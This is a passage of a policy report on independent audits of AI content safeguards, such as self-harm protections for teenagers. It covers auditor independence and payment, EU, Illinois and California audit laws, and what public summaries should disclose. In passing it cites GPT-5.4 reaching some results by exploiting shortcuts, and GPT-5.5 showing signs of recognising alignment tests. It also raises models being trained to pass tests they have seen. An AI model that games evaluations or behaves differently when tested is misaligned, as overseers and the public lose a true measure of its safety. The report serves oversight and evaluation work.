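Model theft is a weaker objection to most audits of content safeguards, because an auditor can switch off a filter through a controlled connection without receiving a copy of the model. Users' conversations are harder to protect. An auditor looking for teenagers the detector missed has to read some private messages about self-harm, and a leak would hurt the teenagers more than the company. The auditor could read the messages on the company's premises with names removed, although details in a message can still identify its writer.

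The auditor also needs to keep the tests confidential, because a company that sees the test conversations can train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the tests without the auditor's consent. The auditor can also plant distinctive text in the tests and later check whether a new model has learned it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

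AI companies mostly decide whether to admit an auditor, which one and on what terms. The organisations that assess their models rely on donations and on payments from the companies. The best argument for this arrangement is that it needs no new law and a company has good reason to cooperate with an auditor it has chosen.

An auditor paid by the company it examines may be lenient in order to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues say that the fee should never depend on the result, but concede that this rule alone is not enough. They cite the "rubber stamping" that they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 financial crisis. Charitable funding only partly solves the problem, because the auditor still needs the company's permission to examine its next model and might soften a finding to keep that access.

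A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the company for the work. The company could no longer shop for a lenient firm, and the auditor would have little reason to please it. This arrangement needs a law and a regulator able to tell good auditors from bad ones. It could also expose auditors to political pressure.

Under a pooled fund, every company pays a levy, and a regulator or other independent body spends the money on audits. No auditor then depends on one company's fee, and the fund can pay for audits that no company would have volunteered for. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could support many more audits. They estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million, which is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion. But if an industry association ran the fund, the companies might still influence the choice of auditor.

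Insurers could also pay for audits. If an auditor overlooks a fault in a product, an insurer that covers the resulting harm loses money, so it wants an accurate report. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and they have little reason to investigate harm they don't cover.

Another option is for the government to license private verification bodies. The government decides how much risk is acceptable, and the bodies work out how companies can stay below that level and check that they do. The attraction is that elected governments set the goal while specialists, who can move faster, choose the methods. If companies can choose their verification body, the most lenient one may attract the most business, so the government has to be willing to withdraw licences. It also has to standardise the test conversations and the grading, or each body could measure the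 same limit differently.

Some proposals would also protect AI developers from certain lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people.

There is little direct evidence on which payment model works best. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of them for now, although they wanted progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would not let the audited company pay. Their reasoning suggests that who chooses the auditor matters at least as much as where the money comes from. A company that paid into a common fund but still chose its own auditor could keep rewarding lenient auditors.

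### Conflicts of interest and rotation

Rules can limit the auditor's other ties to the company, whoever pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they examine and that audit firms keep consulting separate from auditing. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and the companies they audit, and public registers of auditors' financial interests.

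The small number of advanced AI companies makes some of these rules hard to apply. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only six AI companies, each paying the same, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. It would need other kinds of clients or a higher limit. Strict waiting periods could exclude many of the people who know the technology best. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

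Rotation requires a company to change its auditor after a set number of years, which limits the familiarity that can make an auditor less critical. A new auditor may also notice what the old one had stopped questioning. But each change loses knowledge of the company's systems, which the lead auditor at AAL-3 is supposed to build up by staying for several years. A compromise would be to keep the lead auditor for a fixed term and have a different team repeat part of the work each year. European law already limits how long one firm can audit a large online platform.

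### Competence and liability

Few people are qualified to do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff who evaluate the safety of advanced AI. They suggest that several organisations work together under a lead auditor responsible for the whole result, since few have all the necessary skills. They also propose accreditation, with a basic qualification and additional ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

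Their examples of specialist qualifications do not include mental health or child protection. Expertise in biological weapons does not qualify someone to judge a reply to a suicidal teenager, so an audit of the self-harm safeguard would need clinicians with authority over the criteria and the grading.

Auditors also risk being sued over honest reports that drive away a company's customers or lower its share price, and most have far less money than the companies they examine. They might sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest products, where an audit would be most valuable. But complete immunity would shield careless auditors from liability for their mistakes. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour limited protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They add that this protection must not create cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for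 harm.

### The supporting role of internal audit

An outside auditor who comes once a year cannot keep up with a product that changes every few weeks. Internal auditors are better placed to do so. Gomez and colleagues compare an in-house team, a fully outsourced one and a mixed arrangement in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. The mixed arrangement makes it easier to give people different levels of access, so the company can restrict its most sensitive information to its own staff.

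In the teenage example, internal auditors could check every month that reviewers had seen flagged conversations in time, that alerts had reached parents, and that the company had completed the repairs it promised. Gomez and colleagues note that reviewing these surrounding systems mainly requires ordinary IT and security auditing skills, which are easier to find than expertise in advanced AI. The outside auditor could then check a sample of the internal team's work and spend more time on the conversations the detector missed.

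Internal auditors still work for the company, so they cannot replace an outside auditor. Gomez and colleagues also recognise that independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders.

### Undeserved credit and immature standards

The public tends to read too much into an audit, so a company could pay for a brief review of its documents and then advertise that independent experts had examined its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Legally requiring an audit also does not guarantee that it will be thorough.

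The main proposed remedy is to give auditors more freedom and require them to state the limits of their work. The auditor, rather than the company, would choose the measures and could widen the scope when a new problem appeared. The report would give the assurance level and list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the company denied. If the company refused access without good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it. These rules would help a regulator or insurer who knows what an assurance level such as AAL-1 means much more than they would help a parent who sees only the words "independently audited" in an advertisement.

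Auditors also lack generally accepted criteria for advanced AI that are detailed enough to use. Rigid standards go out of date quickly and encourage companies to work towards the score, while loose ones let companies look for an auditor who will interpret them generously. Brundage and colleagues propose setting lasting goals but allowing the methods to change, under an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of listed companies in the US. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether both reach the same conclusion.

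Auditors can record their questions, measures and pass mark before testing begins, without waiting for such a body to exist. This prevents anyone from changing the pass mark after seeing the results, but it does not make the pass mark correct. Where experts have no agreed standard, such as for responding to users who keep refusing help, two competent auditors could still give opposite opinions on the same conversations.

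### Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

The law can prevent audits of safeguards against child sexual abuse material. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, notes that possessing or generating this material is illegal in the UK even if it is made entirely with AI. An image generator's refusal is evidence that the safeguard works, but a tester who obtains an image has found a serious fault and may also have committed a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) points out that this danger exists even when a tester creates the image inadvertently. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that the law left developers unable to identify when their safeguards failed or to verify that a repair had worked.

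In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a legal defence when they check whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees to recover costs, and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. According to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

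The power to make these regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, two months after the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law. An auditor can rely on the new defence only after ministers have drafted the regulations, Parliament has approved them, and the Secretary of State has authorised the auditor as a tester.

An auditor can still examine some precautions without generating images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* recommends that developers use its list of digital fingerprints of more than three million known abuse images to keep such images out of training data. An auditor could check whether a developer had done so, but this would not show whether the finished generator could create new abuse images. The foundation also objects that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". Even with the scheme fully in operation, a company could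 decline to seek authorisation and never test its generator for this harm.

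## What the law requires companies to have audited and to publish

Three laws, unlike the British testing scheme, require some AI companies to undergo independent audits and publish something about the results. The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its audit rules will soon apply to ChatGPT. Illinois's SB 315 covers developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots that children use. The laws differ in what the auditor examines and who writes the public account.

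| | EU Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 | California's Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Large developers of the most advanced models | Companies that let under-18s use companion chatbots; exempt until 2032 if annual revenue is below $500 million |
| Subject of the audit | Compliance with the Act's duties, including the duty to reduce risks to minors | Management of catastrophic risk | Policies and controls for child safety |
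| Auditor's independence | No related consulting for a year before or after; no fee that depends on the result; ten-year limit | Independent third party | Independent third party; detailed rules in a separate law, AB 1405 |
| Publication | Auditor's report and company's reply, both with redactions | Summary and redacted report | High-level summary by the company |
| Timing | Yearly; publication within three months | Yearly from 2028; publication within 30 days | By 1 January 2029, then every two years; publication within 90 days |
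| Deadline for repairs | None, but the auditor recommends dates and the company must reply within a month | None listed in the bill's summary | None |

### The European audit and the company's reply

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with all the main duties in the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are harms that a service could cause across society, including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for auditors.

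The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs high but not absolute confidence. If the evidence does not allow a conclusion, the auditor must explain why. The company has to provide the necessary data, including personal data, and give access to its staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. As written, this is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose for their second assurance level.

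However, the auditor does not always have to test the product. The regulation requires tests of the company's internal controls for every duty, but tests of compliance itself only when the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. It mentions chat functions built on large language models as a case in which the auditor should examine the controls first and then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. An auditor who found well-kept records of self-harm alerts might therefore run few test conversations.

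The company also influences the audit criteria, because auditors base them on the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose a company aims to review every flagged conversation within a day and does so, but the auditor thinks a teenager in danger needs a review within an hour. The European Commission says an auditor who finds a company compliant by its own benchmarks, but has remarks about them, should conclude "positive with comments". The published report can contain the criticism, but a reader who looks only at the opinion could miss it.

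The company chooses its auditor, subject to limits in Article 37. The auditor must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the same firm can audit a company for at most ten years in a row. Under the regulation, "other services" include a one-off test of a company's content moderation, so a company that hires specialists to attack its safeguards can't immediately hire them as its auditors.

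When a conclusion is not fully positive, the auditor can recommend specific changes and a timeframe for each. Article 37(6) then gives a company whose audit is not positive one month to adopt an implementation report that sets out how it will carry out the recommendations, or explains why it will not and what it has done instead. The Act sets no deadline for completing the repairs.

Pressure to finish the repair has to come from elsewhere. If the fault breaks the Act, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The following year's auditor must check whether the company met its obligations from the previous audit, and should notice if the company did not reply. Auditors of measures against systemic risks must also compare how the company handled the risk before and after each measure. This comparison is the closest the rules come to requiring a retest, but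 it need not repeat the original test.

Article 42 requires the company to publish the auditor's report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. It must also publish its own assessment of the risks and its measures against them. The company can remove confidential information, or details that could weaken security or harm users, but must send regulators the complete version and its reasons for the removals. The standard template also calls for the auditors' names and the results of any tests.

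### How much of ChatGPT the audit will cover

ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the Act on 31 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced. OpenAI had declared that the service reached at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Although ChatGPT is a chatbot, it can also search the web and cite what it finds.

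It is less clear whether the designation covers conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of the product's audience there. Most people mainly use the chat function. The designation decision does not appear to separate the two functions, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the chat function's status unsettled. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging service.

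They also give two reasons why the audit might cover more. The Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function is arguably one. Even if it is not, OpenAI has to consider how the underlying model's design affects the information search users receive.

A teenager who mentions self-harm and asks ChatGPT to find a local crisis service is using search. Another who mentions self-harm while telling the chatbot over several evenings about poor sleep and missed meals may never trigger a search. If the designation is read narrowly, as covering only search, OpenAI could leave the second teenager's conversations out of its risk assessment, and the auditor might accept this. The wider reading makes more sense for safety because users move between search and chat within the same conversation.

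The choice of category also affects how the audit covers the protection of minors. Article 28 of the Act gives online platforms a specific duty to protect minors, and the delegated regulation explains how to audit it, including by assessing whether age checks work. That duty does not apply to search engines, so ChatGPT's audit covers the protection of children mainly under the general duty to reduce systemic risks.

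OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The first audited period starts then, four months after the Commission notified the company, and the auditor must complete the report within a year. The report is therefore due by about January 2028, OpenAI's reply by about February, and publication by about April, about 19 months after the designation. Researchers may learn something sooner because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, designation also allows approved researchers to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and the company's measures against them.

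### Illinois and catastrophic risk

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to none in the House, and the governor signed it in July. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers of frontier models (the most advanced models) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it every year. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model, and undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits, which begin in 2028. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

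This is faster than the European timetable, and the public gets a version of the auditor's report as well as a summary. But the law covers only some content safeguards. California's SB 53, an earlier law on the same subject, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ways it lists that this could happen include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Refusals and filters that stop a chatbot from giving such help are clearly relevant to an audit of catastrophic risk, as is monitoring accounts for repeated attempts to get it.

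A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm does not create a catastrophic risk in this sense, and neither does an image generator that produces fake intimate pictures, even if it harms thousands of people one at a time. An audit of the company's governance might still find faults that affect ordinary safeguards, but an auditor could give a developer a fully positive opinion under SB 315 without sending its chatbot any messages about suicide.

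### Child safety audits under Adam's Law

California's law is much closer to the running example. Its name refers to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. The bill became law on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text.

California law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots and video game characters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, says that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify.

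From July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them and take reasonable measures against those risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. It must also have a crisis protocol, offer parental controls and publish a child safety policy. Its first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before it releases its first chatbot if that is later. Further audits are due every two years. The company also needs an audit before releasing a substantial change if it assesses that the change will increase the risk to children. This last rule partly addresses the problem of audits going out of date, but it relies on the company's own assessment.

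Companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audit until 2032, which could include small companies whose only product is a companion chatbot. Companies that do not admit children are also exempt, but they must publish a description of how they check ages. Anthropic would probably be exempt for this reason, because it requires Claude's users to be adults. If so, no audit under Adam's Law would examine how Claude treats a sixteen-year-old whom the age check missed.

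The auditor's main task is to report whether the company has adopted suitable policies and followed them. The report must describe the company's protective measures and document the tests of how well they work, but the law does not require the auditor to run any tests. The law entitles the auditor to all reasonably necessary documents but has no provision on access to the model, the filters or live accounts. The company can insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. This is what Lam and colleagues call indirect verification, although an auditor could do more under professional standards.

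When a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify the parent through a linked account, give the child quick access to a crisis line, or do both. An auditor could therefore find a company compliant even if it never alerted a parent. A parent who wants to know whether alerts work would need a more specific finding.

### Who can audit a chatbot in California

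The Legislature wrote two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. AB 1405 became law a day before Adam's Law, so the shorter version should apply. The longer version would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and banned payment that depended on the results. The shorter version has neither rule, although the official summary at the head of the law still mentions the perjury clause.

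*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Registered auditors cannot have financial, business or employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which would probably rule out a fee based on the result. They cannot audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a substantial role in the audited matter as an employee of the company. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while the audit is under way. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

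AB 1405's rules bind registered auditors, but registration does not become compulsory until 1 January 2029, the deadline for companies with existing chatbots to complete their first audit. A company could apparently hire an unregistered auditor in 2028. The only safeguard then would be that Adam's Law calls for an "independent third-party auditor", a term it does not define. The state could reduce the problem by opening the register early.

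AB 1405 also improves the full report. For each fault, the auditor must, if appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably address it. The report must also disclose anything the auditor did not assess and any serious gaps in access or evidence. An outsider would need these details to judge the audit, but the auditor sends them to the company, and neither law requires the company to publish them.

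### What California's public will see

Within 30 business days of receiving the audit report, the company must send a summary to the state's Attorney General. The summary must cover the auditor's findings on policies, protective measures, internal controls and any serious departures from the law. A responsible officer must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury.

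The company has 90 days to post on its website a "high-level summary" of the results of the auditor's assessment. The summary does not have to include a failure rate, a list of findings, the auditor's name or a plan for repairs, and the officer's attestation does not cover it. A company could report that the auditor had found its crisis protocol "substantially effective, with opportunities for improvement" without saying what could be improved.

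The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the company may first make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and privacy. The report stays confidential, although the Attorney General can use it in enforcement. The Attorney General will have the company's summary and consumer complaints to use in deciding whether there is cause. The office must set up a public reporting system for those complaints by January 2028.

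Adam's Law sets no deadline for repairs, but a company can still face penalties if a fault violates its ordinary duties under the law. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order changes. Children who suffer actual harm from some kinds of violation, or their parents, can sue. These risks give a company with a bad audit good reason to make repairs, but also to describe the findings as mildly as it can.

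SB 243, which California passed in 2025, already requires companies to publish their protocol for suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post data from the reports. Those counts will not include users in danger who got no referral.

### How the publication duty changed

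Adam's Law grew out of a proposed ballot measure. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. He feared the bill might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots. Its sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules. OpenAI proposed a rival measure in December that largely repeated existing law. CalMatters reported that the two organisations then agreed on a joint measure, which would have required independent audits of child safety risks and reports to the Attorney General.

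Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 243, called the agreement a significant breakthrough but thought legislators should handle the matter. The measure would have amended the state constitution, making the rules hard to update, whereas legislative hearings would let the public comment. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups also criticised the measure. One advocacy group, Children Now, said it contained loopholes and limited enforcement. Business groups also preferred the Legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) argued that everyone with a stake could take part there. OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped the measure, and Padilla's bill adopted much of its framework.

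The bill originally made the state responsible for informing the public. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the April 2026 version, under which the Attorney General would write rules for yearly audits and receive every full report. From 2028, the office would publish an annual report with a high-level summary of each audit, data on compliance and faults, and recommendations for parents. Qualified researchers could study the audits under confidentiality agreements. A version of the companion bill, AB 2023, which CalMatters also publishes, would have had the auditor send the full report directly to the Attorney General rather than through the company.

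Even then, the full reports were to be confidential. The Senate committee said this was because they would contain the auditors' proprietary information. The stated reason in the final law is instead to protect the audited companies' proprietary information.

In May, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned of "major costs annually" to the Attorney General for producing the public report. The plan remained in the 25 June version. In its analysis of that version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the competing positions. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a supporter, praised the system of outside audits and state standards. The business coalition objected to duties it considered burdensome and overly prescriptive, and American Innovators Network said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. Oakland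 Privacy, which wanted the bill to protect adults too, recommended audits every two years instead of every year.

The final version of the bill, which the Senate approved by 39 votes to none on 31 August, no longer included the Attorney General's annual report, the office's power to write audit rules, its automatic access to full reports or the researchers' access. It also changed the audits to every two years, as Oakland Privacy had asked, and exempted smaller companies until 2032. Legislators may have dropped the annual report because of the cost to the state, but the committee papers from before the change do not show whether they did.

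A company must post its summary within 90 days of the audit, so parents do not have to wait for the annual state report that earlier versions of the bill required. But that report would have come from an office that had read the full audit and had no product to sell, and it would have let readers compare companies in one place. In a December 2025 letter, 42 state attorneys general had asked AI companies for even more, including audits that regulators could review and freedom for outside evaluators to publish without a company's approval.

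### Rules that stop short of an audit

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks on a similar scale. They agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

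An external evaluator under the code tests a model for particular risks but does not have to say whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and the code does not require the evaluator's report to be public. The developer gives the EU's AI Office a full account of its safety framework and of each model, but publishes summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive details. Like the Illinois law, the code focuses on large-scale harm, so it is a poor guide to how a chatbot treats an individual teenager in distress.

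California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law also creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and establishes civil penalties. Developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they don't have to use any. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required independent audits.

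Newsom has since signed SB 813, on the same day as AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. The arrangement resembles the proposal for licensed private verifiers. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it the first of its kind in the US.

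New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the pattern of SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state may learn from the incident reports that a safeguard has already failed badly. But neither law requires an independent auditor to check whether the published safeguards work.

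## What a public summary should say and when repairs should be due

California's law leaves the contents of an audit's public summary largely to the company, and international guidance does not yet specify what the summary should include. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, has issued guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), but it covers neither safeguard testing nor the interpretation of results.

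A more useful starting point is *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard set of facts to publish with any evaluation of an AI model. An audit card describes the auditors, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also gives the auditors' assumptions, why they chose their methods, and the limits of the results.

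Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, some by developers and some by outside bodies, against this template. All 20 gave at least a general account of the procedure. Only seven specified the evaluators' access and resources, and three covered how the company had selected evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Those three mostly described people hired to provide a human comparison, not the main evaluators. None of the 20 stated what would make its results out of date. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could earn full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it.

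The audit card has no entry for repairs. A summary of a safeguard audit needs one because people keep using the product after the audit ends.

### The product, the scope and the auditor's access

The summary should identify the product, the version and the dates of the tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports also describe the model's settings, the tools it could use and the safeguards in place. For the teenage example, the entry might be "teen version of the app, in English, with all filters on". The auditor should also state which changes would mean the results no longer apply.

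The scope should list each exclusion and the reason for it, as Brundage and colleagues propose. If the auditor did not test the age system, the results apply only to teenagers the product has already recognised as teenagers. A parent might reasonably ignore an untested language that nobody in the family speaks, but should worry if the company refused to hand over its alert logs.

The summary should also state what access the auditor had and how long the audit lasted. A clean result after a week with ordinary accounts is much weaker evidence than one after three months with access to logs and the ability to turn filters on and off.

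### Methods, failure rates and severity

Readers need to know who wrote the test conversations, how many distinct scenarios they covered, who graded the replies and how often the graders were wrong, but they don't need the full method. The European Commission's audit rules require auditors to describe the methods they planned before the audit began and any later changes. This makes it harder to quietly drop a test because its results were awkward.

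The auditor should also disclose any results it excluded. OpenAI's playbook gives an example from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which estimated the length of task the model could complete. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six when METR excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts. Exclusions can also change the results of safeguard tests. Suppose a chatbot fails 60 of 400 test conversations, or 15%. If the auditor discards 20 of the failures as unrealistic, the rate falls to 40 of 380, or about 10.5%. There may be good reasons to discard them, but the summary should give both figures.

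A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The playbook cites work by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, on whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test. If a chatbot treats simulated teenagers more carefully than real ones, the measured failure rate will be too low, so the summary should state whether the auditor checked for this.

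A public summary should give the denominator and an error range for every failure rate. Four failures in 40 conversations and 40 in 400 are both 10%, but the 95% range is about 4–23% for the first and 7–13% for the second. A company that advertised "only 10%" after 40 conversations would be hiding that the true rate could be twice as high.

The failure rate does not measure how severe the failures are. A cold reply to a distressed teenager and a reply that supplies a method of self-harm may both count as failures, but the second is far more dangerous. The auditor should define severity levels and the pass mark before testing. European auditors must similarly state a "materiality threshold", the point beyond which errors or shortfalls would affect their conclusions.

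The opinion should come with its main reason in ordinary language. Most parents would learn little from "positive with comments", but they would know what to watch for if they read "The alerts work, but reviewers take up to nine hours to send them at weekends."

### Conflicts of interest and the company's reply

Readers should know who chose the auditor, who paid, whether the auditor does other work for the company, and whether a contract limited what the auditor could publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum recommends an AI evaluation standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The European rules go further and require auditors to attach their contract with the company to the audit report.

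The company also deserves a chance to reply, since auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions. They say the final record should, where appropriate, include the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI did a version of this when outsiders reviewed its risk tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected others.

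For a safeguard audit, the company should accept or dispute each finding, describe the repair and give a date. The auditor should then add the retest result. If the auditor has not retested a repair, the summary should call it "announced" rather than "complete".

### What the auditor can withhold

Some details should stay out of the public version:

- **Working attack prompts.** Anyone could copy them. The auditor can describe the type of attack and withhold the wording.
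- **Hazardous detail.** If a chatbot supplied a method of self-harm, publishing the method could hurt someone even after the company had repaired the fault.
- **Personal data.** Classmates might recognise a teenager from details in a real conversation.
- **Trade secrets.** A company may have a fair claim to protect the design of its detector or the code behind its filters.

Most of the test conversations should also stay private so that the retest remains fair. Brundage and colleagues add that in fields such as biosecurity, the test questions and answers may themselves be hazardous.

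How long a detail should stay private depends on why it was withheld. The auditor can usually publish the type of attack, and sometimes its wording, after a retest shows that the repair works. An attack that also works on other companies' products has to stay private for longer. The auditor should never publish personal data or methods of self-harm.

Trade secrecy is the easiest ground for withholding findings to abuse. A company could argue that its failure rate is commercially sensitive because competitors would use it in their advertising, but that argument would cover almost any bad result. To withhold a detail, the company should have to show that publishing it would help a competitor build a product, not just criticise one.

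None of these grounds normally justifies hiding that a finding exists, how severe it is, how often the failure occurs or whether the company has repaired it. The main exception is an unrepaired fault that an attacker could exploit. If a filter against biological weapons failed mostly in one language, a table of failure rates by language would show attackers which language to use. The auditor could publish the overall result and delay the table.

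When the auditor withholds something, the summary should say what was withheld. An entry such as "One critical finding; attack wording withheld until the retest" protects the public while still disclosing the fault. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair, and would send disputes about redaction to arbitration. However, the minimum they propose for the public is the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, so a company could meet it without publishing a failure rate or a repair date.

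### Full reports, summaries and delays

Full publication gives other experts the most to check, but it exposes everything on the list above. Employees may also speak less frankly to an auditor if they expect the public to read what they say.

A redacted report keeps much of the auditor's reasoning, so specialists can still challenge it. Few parents would read one, and Staufer and colleagues' interviews suggest that even policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. A company that controls the redactions may also remove too much.

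The public can get a short summary while a regulator gets the full report. The summary suits most readers, and the regulator can check whether it is honest. The arrangement fails if the regulator lacks the staff to read the report or, as in California, can obtain it only with a specific reason.

Delaying publication gives the company time to repair a fault before attackers learn about it, but users continue to rely on a safeguard that the auditor knows is broken. In the teenage example, there is little reason to wait, because this is a serious drawback and telling parents that some alerts never arrive would not help anyone attack the system.

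Combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone. The auditor could publish a summary immediately and a redacted report soon afterwards, send the regulator the full report, and delay publishing only the details that would help an attacker.

### Who controls the text

The company can influence a report by correcting its facts, removing confidential details or refusing to approve publication. Refusal is the most dangerous of the three, because readers never learn what the report contained.

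In their December 2025 letter, the 42 Attorneys General (2025) asked thirteen AI companies to give up this power, but only over evaluations of unreleased systems by independent outsiders, such as academics and civil society groups. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against these evaluators. They did not ask for the same freedom to publish formal audits.

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the opposite arrangement, in which it reviews and approves what outside assessors publish, to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. One contract excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication and lists no grounds for refusal. Another makes both the assessor's work and the terms of the contract confidential. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after such a review, so OpenAI does not block everything, but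 readers cannot tell whether an assessor wanted to publish something else.

The best argument for letting a company approve publication is that it may otherwise refuse to show outsiders an unreleased model. In most places, no law requires it to give that access. The European audit rules avoid this problem by requiring the company to provide access and forbidding it to interfere with the auditor's report.

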